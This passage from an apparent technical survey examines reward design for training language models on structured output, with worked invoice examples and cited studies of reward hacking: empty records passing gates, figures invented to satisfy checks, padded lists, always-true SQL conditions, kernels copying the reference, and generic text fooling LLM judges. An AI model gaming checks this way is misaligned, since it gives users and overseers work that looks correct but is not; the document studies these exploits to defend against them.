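$$r_i = r_{\text{pass},i} + r_{\text{syntax},i} + \alpha\, r_{\text{exec},i} + \alpha\, r_{\text{AST},i}$$

Here $r_{\text{AST}}$ measures how closely the program's structure matches a reference program, and $\alpha$ is the group's average syntax score. As more programs parse, execution and structure count for more. However, if the syntax score is pass-or-fail and every program in a group fails, $\alpha$ is zero, so the structural comparison drops out of the reward for a group that has no other signal.

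*RODS* (2026) trains agents to use tools over several turns. Its first stage rewards only format and valid calls, and later stages reward the share of turns that the agent resolves. The published formula for the first stage appears to contain a mistake, because it gives a reward only if at least one call was malformed or failed to run. An agent whose calls all succeeded would get zero.

Other schedules change the weights gradually. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) moves from rewards that help the model learn the format towards rewards for the program's logic, but keeps the weight on valid syntax at 0.10 throughout. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent extra credit for calling tools and changes its weight over time to keep it from competing with the reward for correct answers later in training. Without the extra credit, the agent did not learn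 to use tools, because its early attempts failed on errors such as missing imports and undefined variables.

A fixed schedule can tighten the gate too early for one model and too late for another. A designer could instead track the share of groups with no valid output and switch to a hard gate when that share becomes small. Tracking the share also reveals prompts on which the model still never produces a valid output, which the average valid rate can hide.

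## Outputs that pass every check without doing the task

A model can earn a high reward with outputs that pass every check but lack the right content. The table sorts these exploits by the part of the reward they use.

| Part of the reward | Exploit | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | Smallest valid output | A record with no lines and a total of zero |
| Consistency check | Figures invented to agree | A unit price changed to fit a misread amount |
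| Credit for matches | Padding | Two readings of the same line |
| Test data or reference | Accidental match or copying | A query that counts suppliers instead of invoices, where each supplier has one invoice |
| Language-model judge | Generic text in place of content | "Please check all totals" instead of a specific warning |

### The smallest valid record

Suppose the invoice schema allows any number of lines. A record with the right supplier and date, an empty list of lines and a total of 0.00 passes the hard gate. There are no lines to break an equation, and the total matches the sum of an empty list, which is zero.

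Suppose two of a record's three fields match the reference. The record's score depends on whether the designer divides the number of matches by the number of fields in the reference (recall) or in the record (precision). F1 combines the two by dividing twice the number of matches by the total number of fields in the record and the reference.

| Score | Empty list, total of zero | Output D, with 9 of 12 fields correct |
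|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The nearly blank record earns almost as much as output D when the reward is precision alone. It earns much less under recall, but if every other record in its group fails the gate, it still gets the same advantage as a perfect record would. It also earns more on average than a full attempt whose chance of passing is below the break-even probability.

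A designer can require a minimum amount of content. But if the schema demands at least one line, the model can invent one, just as it could when the schema required positive figures. An invented line may be worse for the accountant than a missing list because it is harder to notice. Zhang and Stadie's minimum lengths, which stopped evidence lists from shrinking, have a similar weakness because useless items count toward the minimum. A designer can also withhold credit for the supplier and date until at least one line is correct. The model then has to read part of the invoice, but it could stop after the easiest line.

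Similar exploits occur in code. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write GPU kernels and at one stage gave credit for code that compiled or ran. The models optimized for these steps and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. The final reward gives no credit for incorrect kernels.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal's *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) describes a comparable weakness in AgentTune, a public program for training agents that use tools. On yes-or-no questions about a database, an agent could run a query with the condition `1 = 1`, which is always true, and answer "yes". If "yes" was correct, the agent scored 3.10, the same as an agent that ran a genuine query. If not, it scored −2.0. The correct answer was "yes" for 314 of the 360 questions, so the exploit scored 2.45 on average.

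AgentTune's maintainers have since fixed the reward. The exploit scored 2.20 with Rai and colleagues' patch, and 1.20 with an added optional check on the query's result. A genuine query scored 5.10 with that check, so checking the result separated the two much more clearly than the patch alone.

### Figures invented to agree

Suppose the model misreads the first amount on the invoice as 54.00 instead of 45.00 and copies everything else correctly. Two equations then fail, because 10 times 4.50 is not 54.00 and the three amounts add up to 162.00, not 153.00. Changing the unit price to 5.40 and the total to 162.00 makes every equation hold but adds two more errors.

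| Record | Correct fields | Score without a gate | With a hard gate | With a softened gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount misread, all else correct | 11 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Unit price and total changed to fit | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Amount corrected to 45.00 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As with outputs C and D, the score alone ranks the two records correctly, but the hard gate and the softened gate both give a higher reward to the record with the invented figures. The softened gate multiplies the score by the share of equations that hold. A weighted sum of the check and the score also gives that record a higher reward unless the check's weight is less than a sixth of the score's, because the record gains the full weight of the check and loses only 2/12 of the score's weight.

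The equations can also help the model find the right answer. Both broken equations imply an amount of 45.00, so the model could correct its mistake by arithmetic and earn the full reward. Whether it does may depend on the order of the fields, because a model cannot go back and change a figure it has already written. If the quantity and unit price come first, it can multiply them to get the amount. But if it writes the amount first and misreads it, it can pass only by changing later figures to fit.

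One defence is to require every figure to appear somewhere on the invoice. This rejects the record with invented figures, because neither 5.40 nor 162.00 is on the page. But a record with a single line, for 1 item at 153.00, could still pass if the number 1 appears elsewhere on the invoice. That record has the right supplier, date and total, so it scores 0.25 with equal weights, and 0.44 if the total is given a weight of 5 to avoid undervaluing it. The rule would also reject correct records of invoices that do not print the line amounts, because the model has to calculate them.

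The parts of an output can agree with each other and still be wrong. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch videos and name the emotions people show. The model wrote its reasoning before its answer, and one reward measured how closely the emotions in the two matched. This reward did not improve accuracy when used alone, but a reward that compared the emotions in the reasoning with the reference labels did. Lian and colleagues explain that supervised training had already taught the model to make its reasoning and answer agree.

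### Padding a list

Lian and colleagues' model also learned to write long lists of emotions. Its accuracy reward was an F1 score computed after grouping words with similar meanings and removing duplicates. If the reference is "happy, surprised" and the model answers "happy, joyful, cheerful, surprised, astonished", grouping leaves only the two correct emotions, so the answer scores 1. Synonyms don't lower the score, and a longer list is more likely to include every emotion in the reference.

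To discourage this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty factor whenever the answer had more words than the reference. Writing $n$ for the number of words in the answer and $m$ for the number in the reference, they tried three factors:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

| Factor | Value for the five-word answer above | Test score | Overlong answers |
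|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | Yes |
| $P_1$ | 0.25 | 67.60 | No |
| $P_2$ | 0.40 | 67.79 | No |
| $P_3$ | 0.43 | 68.05 | No |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by less than a point, but Lian and colleagues found that the strictest, $P_1$, also degraded the reward. The test score can't show whether shorter lists are better, because it ignores synonyms just as the reward does.

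Results on other tasks suggest the remedy was incomplete. On four sentiment benchmarks, which mainly call for a positive or negative judgement, the model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than an earlier version without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to an excess of specific emotion words. The tested model was probably the one trained with $P_3$, since both have a main score of 68.05.

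As written, $P_3$ is also flawed because a one-word reference makes $\log m$ zero, so any longer answer gets no reward. In that case, the penalty that Lian and colleagues intended to be the most lenient is the harshest.

A model can also pad a record to avoid choosing between two readings. Suppose it considers 10 and 16 equally likely for the first quantity on the invoice. If it picks one and makes the other figures fit, it gets either 12 or 9 fields right, for an average score of 0.88. If it instead lists both versions of the line and adds up all four amounts, only the total is wrong, so the record's recall is 0.92 whichever reading is correct. Its F1 is only 0.81, because the extra line adds three fields to the record, so choosing one reading scores higher under F1.

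F1 still rewards some guesses. If $T$ of the $n$ items in an answer are correct and the reference has $m$ items, the score is $F = 2T/(n+m)$. Adding an item that is correct with probability $q$ changes the expected score to

$$\frac{2T + 2q}{n+m+1}$$

Adding an item raises the expected F1 score whenever $q > F/2$, where $q$ is the probability that the item is correct and $F$ is the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.4 gains by adding any item that is more than 20% likely to be correct, while one with an F1 of 0.9 needs a probability above 45%. Padding therefore helps weak models most. Giving one point for each correct item and subtracting one for each wrong item would raise the threshold to 50% for every model, but would also encourage the model to omit lines that are hard to read.

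### Queries that are right by accident

An execution reward that uses one database accepts any query that happens to return the right result there. Rai and colleagues asked an agent how many different customers had bought groceries in a certain year, and it counted orders instead. Each of those customers had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query received full credit. On an altered copy of the database, the correct answer was 12, but the agent's query returned 15.

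Their alternative reward also runs the final query on hidden copies of the database. Let $C_k$ be 1 if the query and the reference return the same result on database $k$, and 0 otherwise, with $k=0$ for the original. The strict version of the reward is

$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

Each copy has one change to the rows the question is about. Some changes, such as adding new customers, alter the correct answer and so catch a query that returns a memorised number. Others leave the answer unchanged but expose a common bug. For example, adding a cancelled order catches queries that don't exclude cancelled orders.

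Before training, Rai and colleagues audited the reward on 1,302 synthetic questions about a retail business. They wrote 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,839 deliberate exploits. No version of the reward rejected a correct query. The table gives the share of buggy queries and exploits that earned full credit.

| Databases used | Buggy queries (%) | Exploits (%) |
|---|---|---|
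| Original only | 29.5 | 54.1 |
| Original and randomly chosen copies | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Original and copies chosen to expose the known bugs | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The 1.5% figure shows how well the reward catches bugs its designers anticipated. The 16.8% figure is a better guide to other bugs, and copies from a separate generator, built without those bugs in mind, gave a similar 17.2%. The random copies didn't help catch some bugs. For example, queries that wrongly included customers without orders earned full credit 40% of the time with or without them.

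The exploits included 1,302 queries that returned the answer as a constant and 235 that selected rows by memorised identification numbers. All of these queries earned full credit on the original database. Testing on the random copies caught every constant query but missed 54 of the 235 with memorised numbers, because the same rows were still correct in those cases. The remaining exploits returned no rows and never earned credit, since the researchers had excluded questions with an empty answer.

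Testing queries on a single larger database caught more bugs than testing them on the random copies, and only 7.8% of buggy queries earned full credit. But every query with a constant or memorised numbers still earned full credit. More data makes accidental matches rarer, but memorised answers fail only if the reward also uses data the agent has not seen.

The better audit results did not lead to a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, three times with each reward. They used a milder version of the hidden-copy reward, which required a match on the original database and gave credit for the share of copies matched. On held-out types of question, 8.4% of the queries from models trained with hidden copies were correct on all five test databases, compared with 11.7% for the single-database reward. The difference was −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points in the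 three pairs of runs, so it could be due to chance. On Spider, the models trained with hidden copies scored 1.6 points higher, which was also within the variation between runs.

The two rewards disagreed on only about 5–7% of outputs, so the new one added little training signal. The researchers also examined 48 wrong answers by hand and found no deliberate exploits, so the largest improvement in the audit concerned exploits that the model did not appear to use.

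Accidental matches mattered more in a separate experiment on 36 hard prompts, with one run for each reward. Under the single-database reward, the share of outputs that passed by accident rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. Under the strict version of the hidden-copy reward, it stayed at about 53%. The hidden copies seem to have kept accidental matches from increasing without reducing them. Accuracy on the held-out questions was no higher with the hidden-copy reward (6.3%) than with the single-database reward (7.1%).

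For an exploit to spread during training, it also has to earn a higher reward than a genuine attempt. Rai and colleagues planted a table of stored answers in the databases and used supervised examples to teach the model to read it. The model then read the table in 16.9% of test outputs, and GRPO reduced this to about 2% with either reward. During training, the single-database reward still gave credit for most outputs that read the table, but they averaged 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other outputs.

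### Errors that leave the result unchanged

*Reward Blindness* offers a way to compare which errors different rewards can detect. It defines the sensitivity of a reward $R$ to an error $e$ as

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|$$

If the sensitivity is zero and the baseline is the mean reward, queries with the error have the same average advantage as queries without it. Training then does not systematically remove the error, though its frequency can still change if it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

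| Reward | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|
| Matching the result | Unnecessary tables or subqueries, or a condition on the wrong column that happens to contain the right value |
| Overlap of words with the reference | Wrong conditions for joining tables, which may differ from the right ones by only a few words |
| Matching the reference's tables and columns | Ignoring background information supplied with the question |
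| Matching the reference's structure | Ignoring background information supplied with the question |

Testing queries on altered databases would help catch a condition on the wrong column, because new data can make the query's result differ from the correct one. It would not catch an unnecessary table that never affects the result, but that error matters less to the user, who still gets the right answer from a slower query.

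*Reward Blindness* proposes adding credit for passing automatic error detectors. It tests this in a simulation without a language model, in which GRPO adjusts the probabilities of two types of error. With an execution reward, errors in joining tables stayed at their initial rate of 20% for 2,000 updates when they never changed the result. When 30% of them changed the result, the rate fell to 5.4% after 500 updates. Adding perfect detectors lowered the rate to 2.1%, and adding unreliable ones to 3.3%.

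Unlike the simulated model, which could raise its reward only by making fewer errors, a language model might be able to fool a detector. For example, one proposed term is the share of a query's conditions that match at least one row. A query with one valid and one invalid condition scores 1/2, but adding `1 = 1` twice raises its score to 3/4. *Reward Blindness* recommends giving the execution result at least half the total weight, which prevents a wrong query from scoring higher than a correct one. But when every query in a group is wrong, such padding could still determine which one the update favours.

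### Copies of the reference program

Baronio and colleagues asked models to replace a program written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, with faster code for the graphics chip. A correct kernel earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where $T$ is the running time. An incorrect kernel earned nothing. In early experiments, smaller models such as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Some responses copied it directly. Others included a faulty kernel and fell back on the reference when the kernel failed, or inherited the reference's method and added nothing.

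A copy runs as fast as the reference, so it gets a reward of 1.3. Baronio and colleagues suggest that copies were often the only responses with a positive reward, and that group normalisation then amplified them. They sampled 16 responses per task, so one copy among 15 failures would get an advantage of 3.87. Copying can also beat a genuine solution. A correct kernel that took twice as long as the reference would get a reward of only 0.8. In a group with one such kernel, one copy and 14 failures, the copy's advantage would be 3.26 and the kernel's 1.87.

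The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and gave zero reward to code containing certain terms, including PyTorch's neural-network modules and the Python commands for handling errors. The stronger model used a subtler shortcut on tasks that combined several operations, rewriting the simple ones and leaving the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The researchers then tightened the check to give zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

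Rules that ban particular terms can reject legitimate uses of error handling, and they can miss a banned operation because PyTorch often provides the same operation under more than one name. One of the kernels that Baronio and colleagues present as a success uses the neural-network module for its basic structure, so their actual check must be narrower than the rule they describe.

Another exploit was possible because the benchmark ran the reference implementation first. A new kernel could then reuse the memory that still held the correct output, and pass after calculating only part of the answer. Running the new kernel first fixed this without restricting what the model could write.

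The final model produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of 100 unseen tasks, up from 56% before training. Baronio and colleagues do not report how often exploits occurred before and after they added the checks, so the effect of each check is unknown.

### Credit for content that is missing

A record may include text that a program cannot easily check. Suppose the invoice schema has a notes field, and a language model judges whether the note warns that the printed total doesn't match the line items. The note "Please check all totals" is about the right subject but doesn't identify the problem. If the judge accepts it, the model being trained can earn credit by writing the same note for every invoice.

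*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit and reports it in medical advice. In one case, the response should have asked where the patient lived but said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose with both judges, while held-out scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

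They then took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that a criterion required. As a control, they had GPT-5.5 remove only generic statements from the same responses. The table shows how often the judge still awarded the credit.

| Judge | Required content removed (%) | Generic statements removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
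| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

If credit depended on the required content, the rates in the first column would be close to zero. Some edits may have left traces of that content, which would exaggerate the problem, but those traces are unlikely to account for rates this high.

To remedy this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The scores measure whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a high score for satisfaction cannot make up for missing content. However, the same judge gives all three scores, so if it overlooks missing content when rating satisfaction, it may do so again when checking for the required content.

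A separate check is less exposed to this problem. A small language model reads the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. The researchers kept only questions the small model could not answer without the response. A model could still exploit this check by filling its response with facts that are likely to appear in the questions. To discourage this, the reward gives less credit to irrelevant or padded responses.

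The full method also revises the criteria and their weights during training. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, but other training algorithms also achieved much of the gain over GRPO.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Best other algorithm (%) | MetaRubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

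In a separate test with the 4-billion-parameter models, removing the checks for content and evidence lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another. This is more direct evidence that the checks help, but Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once.

### Penalties for known exploits

A designer who discovers an exploit can build a detector for it and penalize the outputs it flags. To test whether the penalty worked, the designer needs a measure that was not used in training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to evade the detector looks the same as one that has stopped using the exploit.

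*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) added two penalties to a reward for medical multiple-choice questions. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. The first penalty applied when the reasoning resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is", which suggested that the model had gone straight to the answer. The second applied when the model wrote too many words before the opening tag. Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions, using REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

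The table compares training with and without the penalties. The exploit rate is the share of responses that triggered either detector, measured on 200 questions from the same source as the training data and 200 from a different one.

| Model and questions | Exploit rate without penalties (%) | Exploit rate with penalties (%) | Accuracy without penalties (%) | Accuracy with penalties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
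| Llama, same source | 11 | 6 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama, different source | 32 | 36 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen, same source | 23 | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen, different source | 45 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

Qwen's exploit rate fell on both sets by more than chance would explain in samples of this size. The changes in Llama's rate are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, the penalty worked for Llama only on familiar questions.

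All these rates come from the same kinds of detectors as the penalties. A model could avoid the first penalty by stating its answer in unfamiliar words, and the second by keeping its preamble just under the limit. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses, and these people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the original model's. But the original model had received no further training, so the preference could come from the penalised model's extra training rather than from the penalties.

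## Enforcing constraints outside the reward

A trained model can still write an invalid record, however large the floor penalty. Developers who need a firmer limit can enforce validity outside the reward, for example with a program that blocks invalid output before anything uses it.

### Why a finite penalty is not a hard limit

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, gives a short argument that penalties cannot replace hard constraints. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one. The risky action earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty $M$. By the same break-even calculation as for the safe record of zeros, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the risk whenever

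$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

A larger $M$ lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Besanson claims only that such cases exist, not that penalties always fail.

The argument holds only if violations can be arbitrarily unlikely. If a full attempt at an invoice fails at least 5% of the time and $G=1$, any penalty above 19 deters it. But deterring the attempt leaves the record of zeros, which is useless. Besanson's alternative, a constraint that allows no violations, has the same effect here because it forbids the risky action however small $\varepsilon$ is.

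Chance also decides the outcome after Besanson's agent has acted, whereas the validity of a record usually depends only on the prompt and the text. If a model controlled its text perfectly, the best policy would never write an invalid record, as long as invalid records scored below the worst valid one. The argument applies to structured output because real models lack this control. They can learn to attempt more or less of an invoice, but they cannot ensure that an attempt passes.

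Finally, the argument assumes an agent that maximises expected reward, while training with a KL penalty has a different optimum. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy when the KL penalty has weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

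Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. Suppose all valid outputs earn the same reward and all invalid ones earn $D$ less. The odds of an invalid output then fall by a factor of $e^{D/\beta}$. If half the reference model's outputs are invalid and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 leaves about one invalid output in 22,000. A finite penalty never reduces the odds to zero, but in this ideal case a modest one brings them very close. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and GRPO's normalisation changes the reward gap.

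Besanson adds that very large penalties damage the learning signal by making the reward numerically hard to work with. In GRPO, a very large penalty instead almost erases the differences between valid outputs, as in the earlier four-record example.

### Catching failures and trying again

A low failure rate may be enough if a program can check each record before using it and ask for another when the check fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability $q$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $q^k$. At a failure rate of 5%, allowing up to three attempts leaves one invoice in 8,000 without a valid record, and the average invoice needs about 1.05 attempts.

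However, failures on the same invoice are rarely independent. If the 5% consists of long invoices on which the model always fails, retrying does not help. A developer should measure the share of invoices that still have no valid record after $k$ attempts, which cannot be inferred from the average failure rate.

The check also has to run before the output takes effect, since an agent cannot take back a payment by generating another tool call. Besanson's design checks hard constraints at a gate between the agent's decision and the tool, and sends cases that need judgement to a person. In a simulated purchasing task, no hard-constraint violations got past the gate when the checks were exact, which largely follows from the design. When Besanson added errors, the violations that got through increased with the errors in the checks and their enforcement.

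Retrying can reproduce a harm that the validity check caused in training. When the supplier has printed the wrong total, an accurate copy fails the consistency check every time, so the program keeps retrying until the model alters a figure. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting retries and sending an accountant the invoices that still fail.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output during generation. It repeats four steps for every token:

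1. A parser tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar, for example just after the opening quotation mark of the supplier's name.
2. The parser finds the set $A(h_t)$ of tokens that could still lead to a complete valid output, where $h_t$ is the prompt and the text so far.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
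4. The decoder samples a token from these probabilities, and the parser updates its position.

For a token $z_t$, the new probability is

$$q(z_t \mid h_t) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_t \mid h_t)\,\mathbf{1}[z_t \in A(h_t)]}{\alpha(h_t)}, \qquad \alpha(h_t) = \sum_{a \in A(h_t)} \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha$ the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. A model might open its answer with a code fence 90% of the time and with a bare brace 2% of the time. If the grammar allows only the brace, the feasible mass is 0.02 and the constraint raises the brace's probability to 1.

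When a grammar constrains generation, a finished record parses, contains the required fields with the right types, and uses only permitted values where the schema lists them. A record that reaches the length limit can still break off in the middle. Ordinary grammars also can't require that the line amounts add up to the total, or that a product code in one field match a code in another. No grammar can guarantee that the supplier's name is the one on the invoice.

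*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method works not only for ordinary grammars but for any constraint that lets a program determine the permitted next tokens from the text so far. For example, a custom decoder could add up the finished lines of an invoice and force the total to match. But if the model had misread a quantity, the decoder would replace a correct total of 153.00 with a wrong one. Leaving the total out of the model's output and calculating it afterwards would be simpler.

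Blocking tokens also changes how often the model chooses each valid output. Suppose a status field accepts only "paid" or "open", and the invoice is partly paid. Without a constraint, the model would write "part-paid" 81% of the time, "paid" 9% and "open" 10%. Suppose also that "part-paid" and "paid" both begin with the token "pa".

| Method | "paid" | "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid outputs and resample | 47% | 53% |
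| Constrained decoding | 90% | 10% |

The decoder allows "pa" because it can lead to "paid". Once the model has generated "pa", "paid" is the only valid way to finish, so all the probability of "part-paid" goes to "paid". Resampling keeps the model's original odds between the two valid answers. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that, in general, exact conditioning would require weighting each next token by the model's chance of completing it validly.

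### The cost in accuracy, and drafting first

Reddy and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy for six Llama and Qwen models on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under four conditions. In the first two, a correct answer counts even if its format is wrong.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Schema in the prompt | Schema and constrained decoding | Draft, then constrained decoding |
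|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while constrained decoding lowered them by a further 9 to 28. When Reddy and colleagues counted only answers that were both correct and valid, constrained decoding scored within 3.4 points of prompting alone for every model. It eliminated format failures but produced about as many additional wrong answers. That would be a bad trade for an invoice system, because a parser catches format failures but not wrong values.

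Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass. Forcing a series of improbable tokens makes the model continue from text it would rarely write, which can distort its answer. A simpler explanation may be that the schema in their worked example has only one field, for the answer, so a constrained model has to answer immediately, while an unconstrained model can work through the problem first. The loss may be smaller for tasks that need less reasoning, such as copying figures from an invoice.

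Their remedy addresses both explanations. The model first writes a draft without constraints, and constrained decoding then produces the record with the draft in the prompt. This raised average accuracy across the six models and four datasets from 32.9% to 43.5%. On MATH500, however, every model still scored 4 to 19 points lower than with a plain prompt. The draft takes extra computation, although a smaller model can do the second step.

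### Training on constrained samples

Training with constrained decoding would make every sample valid, so no group would lack a valid output. But the update can use token probabilities from either before or after the decoder blocks invalid tokens, and this choice affects what the model learns.

Suppose that at one step the valid tokens $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 10%, and the invalid token $c$ has 80%. Constrained decoding raises $a$ and $b$ to 50% each. If the model samples $a$ and its advantage is 1, the gradient changes the tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) in these proportions:

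| Probabilities used in the update | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unconstrained | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The constrained version gives the correct policy gradient for the model with its decoder, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid $c$. The unconstrained version makes $c$ less likely when the advantage is positive. If the advantage is −1, all the signs reverse and $c$ becomes more likely.

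In a group of two records that differ at this step, with advantages of 1 and −1, the effects on $c$ cancel, but they may not cancel at later steps, after the records have diverged. At points that only low-scoring records reach, the update can keep raising the probability of invalid tokens. This change doesn't show in the output until someone switches the decoder off.

The mismatch can also interfere with GRPO's clipping, which compares a token's probability during training with its probability at sampling. If the sampling software records 50% for $a$ and the training software calculates 10%, the ratio is 0.2 before any update. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, GRPO would ignore the token if its advantage is negative and give it a fifth of its normal weight if positive.

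Tuccio and colleagues use unconstrained probabilities because they want to keep the information in the model's original token probabilities. Rescaling can give a valid sequence a high probability even if the model gave every token in it a low one. Their method needs no reference answers. Its reward combines the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the output with how well that copy can reconstruct the input from the output. Across three tasks and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model with the same decoder. This gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show that unconstrained probabilities work better than rescaled ones.

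### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, directly compared blocking invalid choices with penalising them. They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. To give an order, an agent first had to select a unit by its square. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest.

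Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Others had a mask that blocked most invalid choices, the way constrained decoding blocks tokens. The table gives the average reward over four runs.

| Map | Best of the four penalties | Mask | Mask for sampling but not for updates | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
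| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. Even there, agents trained with a penalty of 1 made almost no invalid choices but harvested nothing, much like a model that produces a valid invoice by filling it with zeros.

The agents that used the mask only for sampling had the same mismatch as Tuccio and colleagues' models. They learned the task, but their behaviour changed far more between updates. On the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that used the mask throughout. Agents trained with a mask also came to depend on it. When the mask was removed, those on the 16 × 16 map selected an unusable square about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

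The comparison exaggerates the weakness of penalties for language models, which often produce valid JSON before any reinforcement learning. An untrained game agent is more like a language model that almost never produces valid output. Penalties may have a less visible drawback, though. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) argues that an agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid also becomes less likely to take it in situations it has not yet visited, where the action may be valid. By the same mechanism, a model penalised for adding a tax field to one schema might omit it from another that requires it.

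In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted masking to language models that play chess. The prompt lists the permitted moves, and the model receives a fixed penalty for choosing any other. The decoder blocks no tokens, so sampling and training use the same probabilities. The list is therefore a soft constraint, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and becomes hard only as the penalty approaches infinity.

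The list also lets Zhang and colleagues steer exploration. If none of the sampled moves is the best one, the program removes those moves from the list and samples again. This avoids the repetition that caused groups of 256 attempts to fail in the passcode task. They report better results than their baselines on chess puzzles and in full games. An invoice prompt could list the company's registered suppliers in the same way, but removing wrong candidates requires a checker that already has the right answer.

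### A target rate and a changing penalty

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed penalty with a target. The designer defines a cost $C(y)$, which is 1 for an invalid output and 0 for a valid one, and chooses the highest acceptable failure rate $d$. Training then tries to maximise the average reward $J_R$ while keeping the average cost $J_C$ at or below $d$. The standard method combines them in a Lagrangian:

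$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the current penalty for an invalid output. After each batch, training adjusts it according to the measured failure rate $\hat{J}_C$, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

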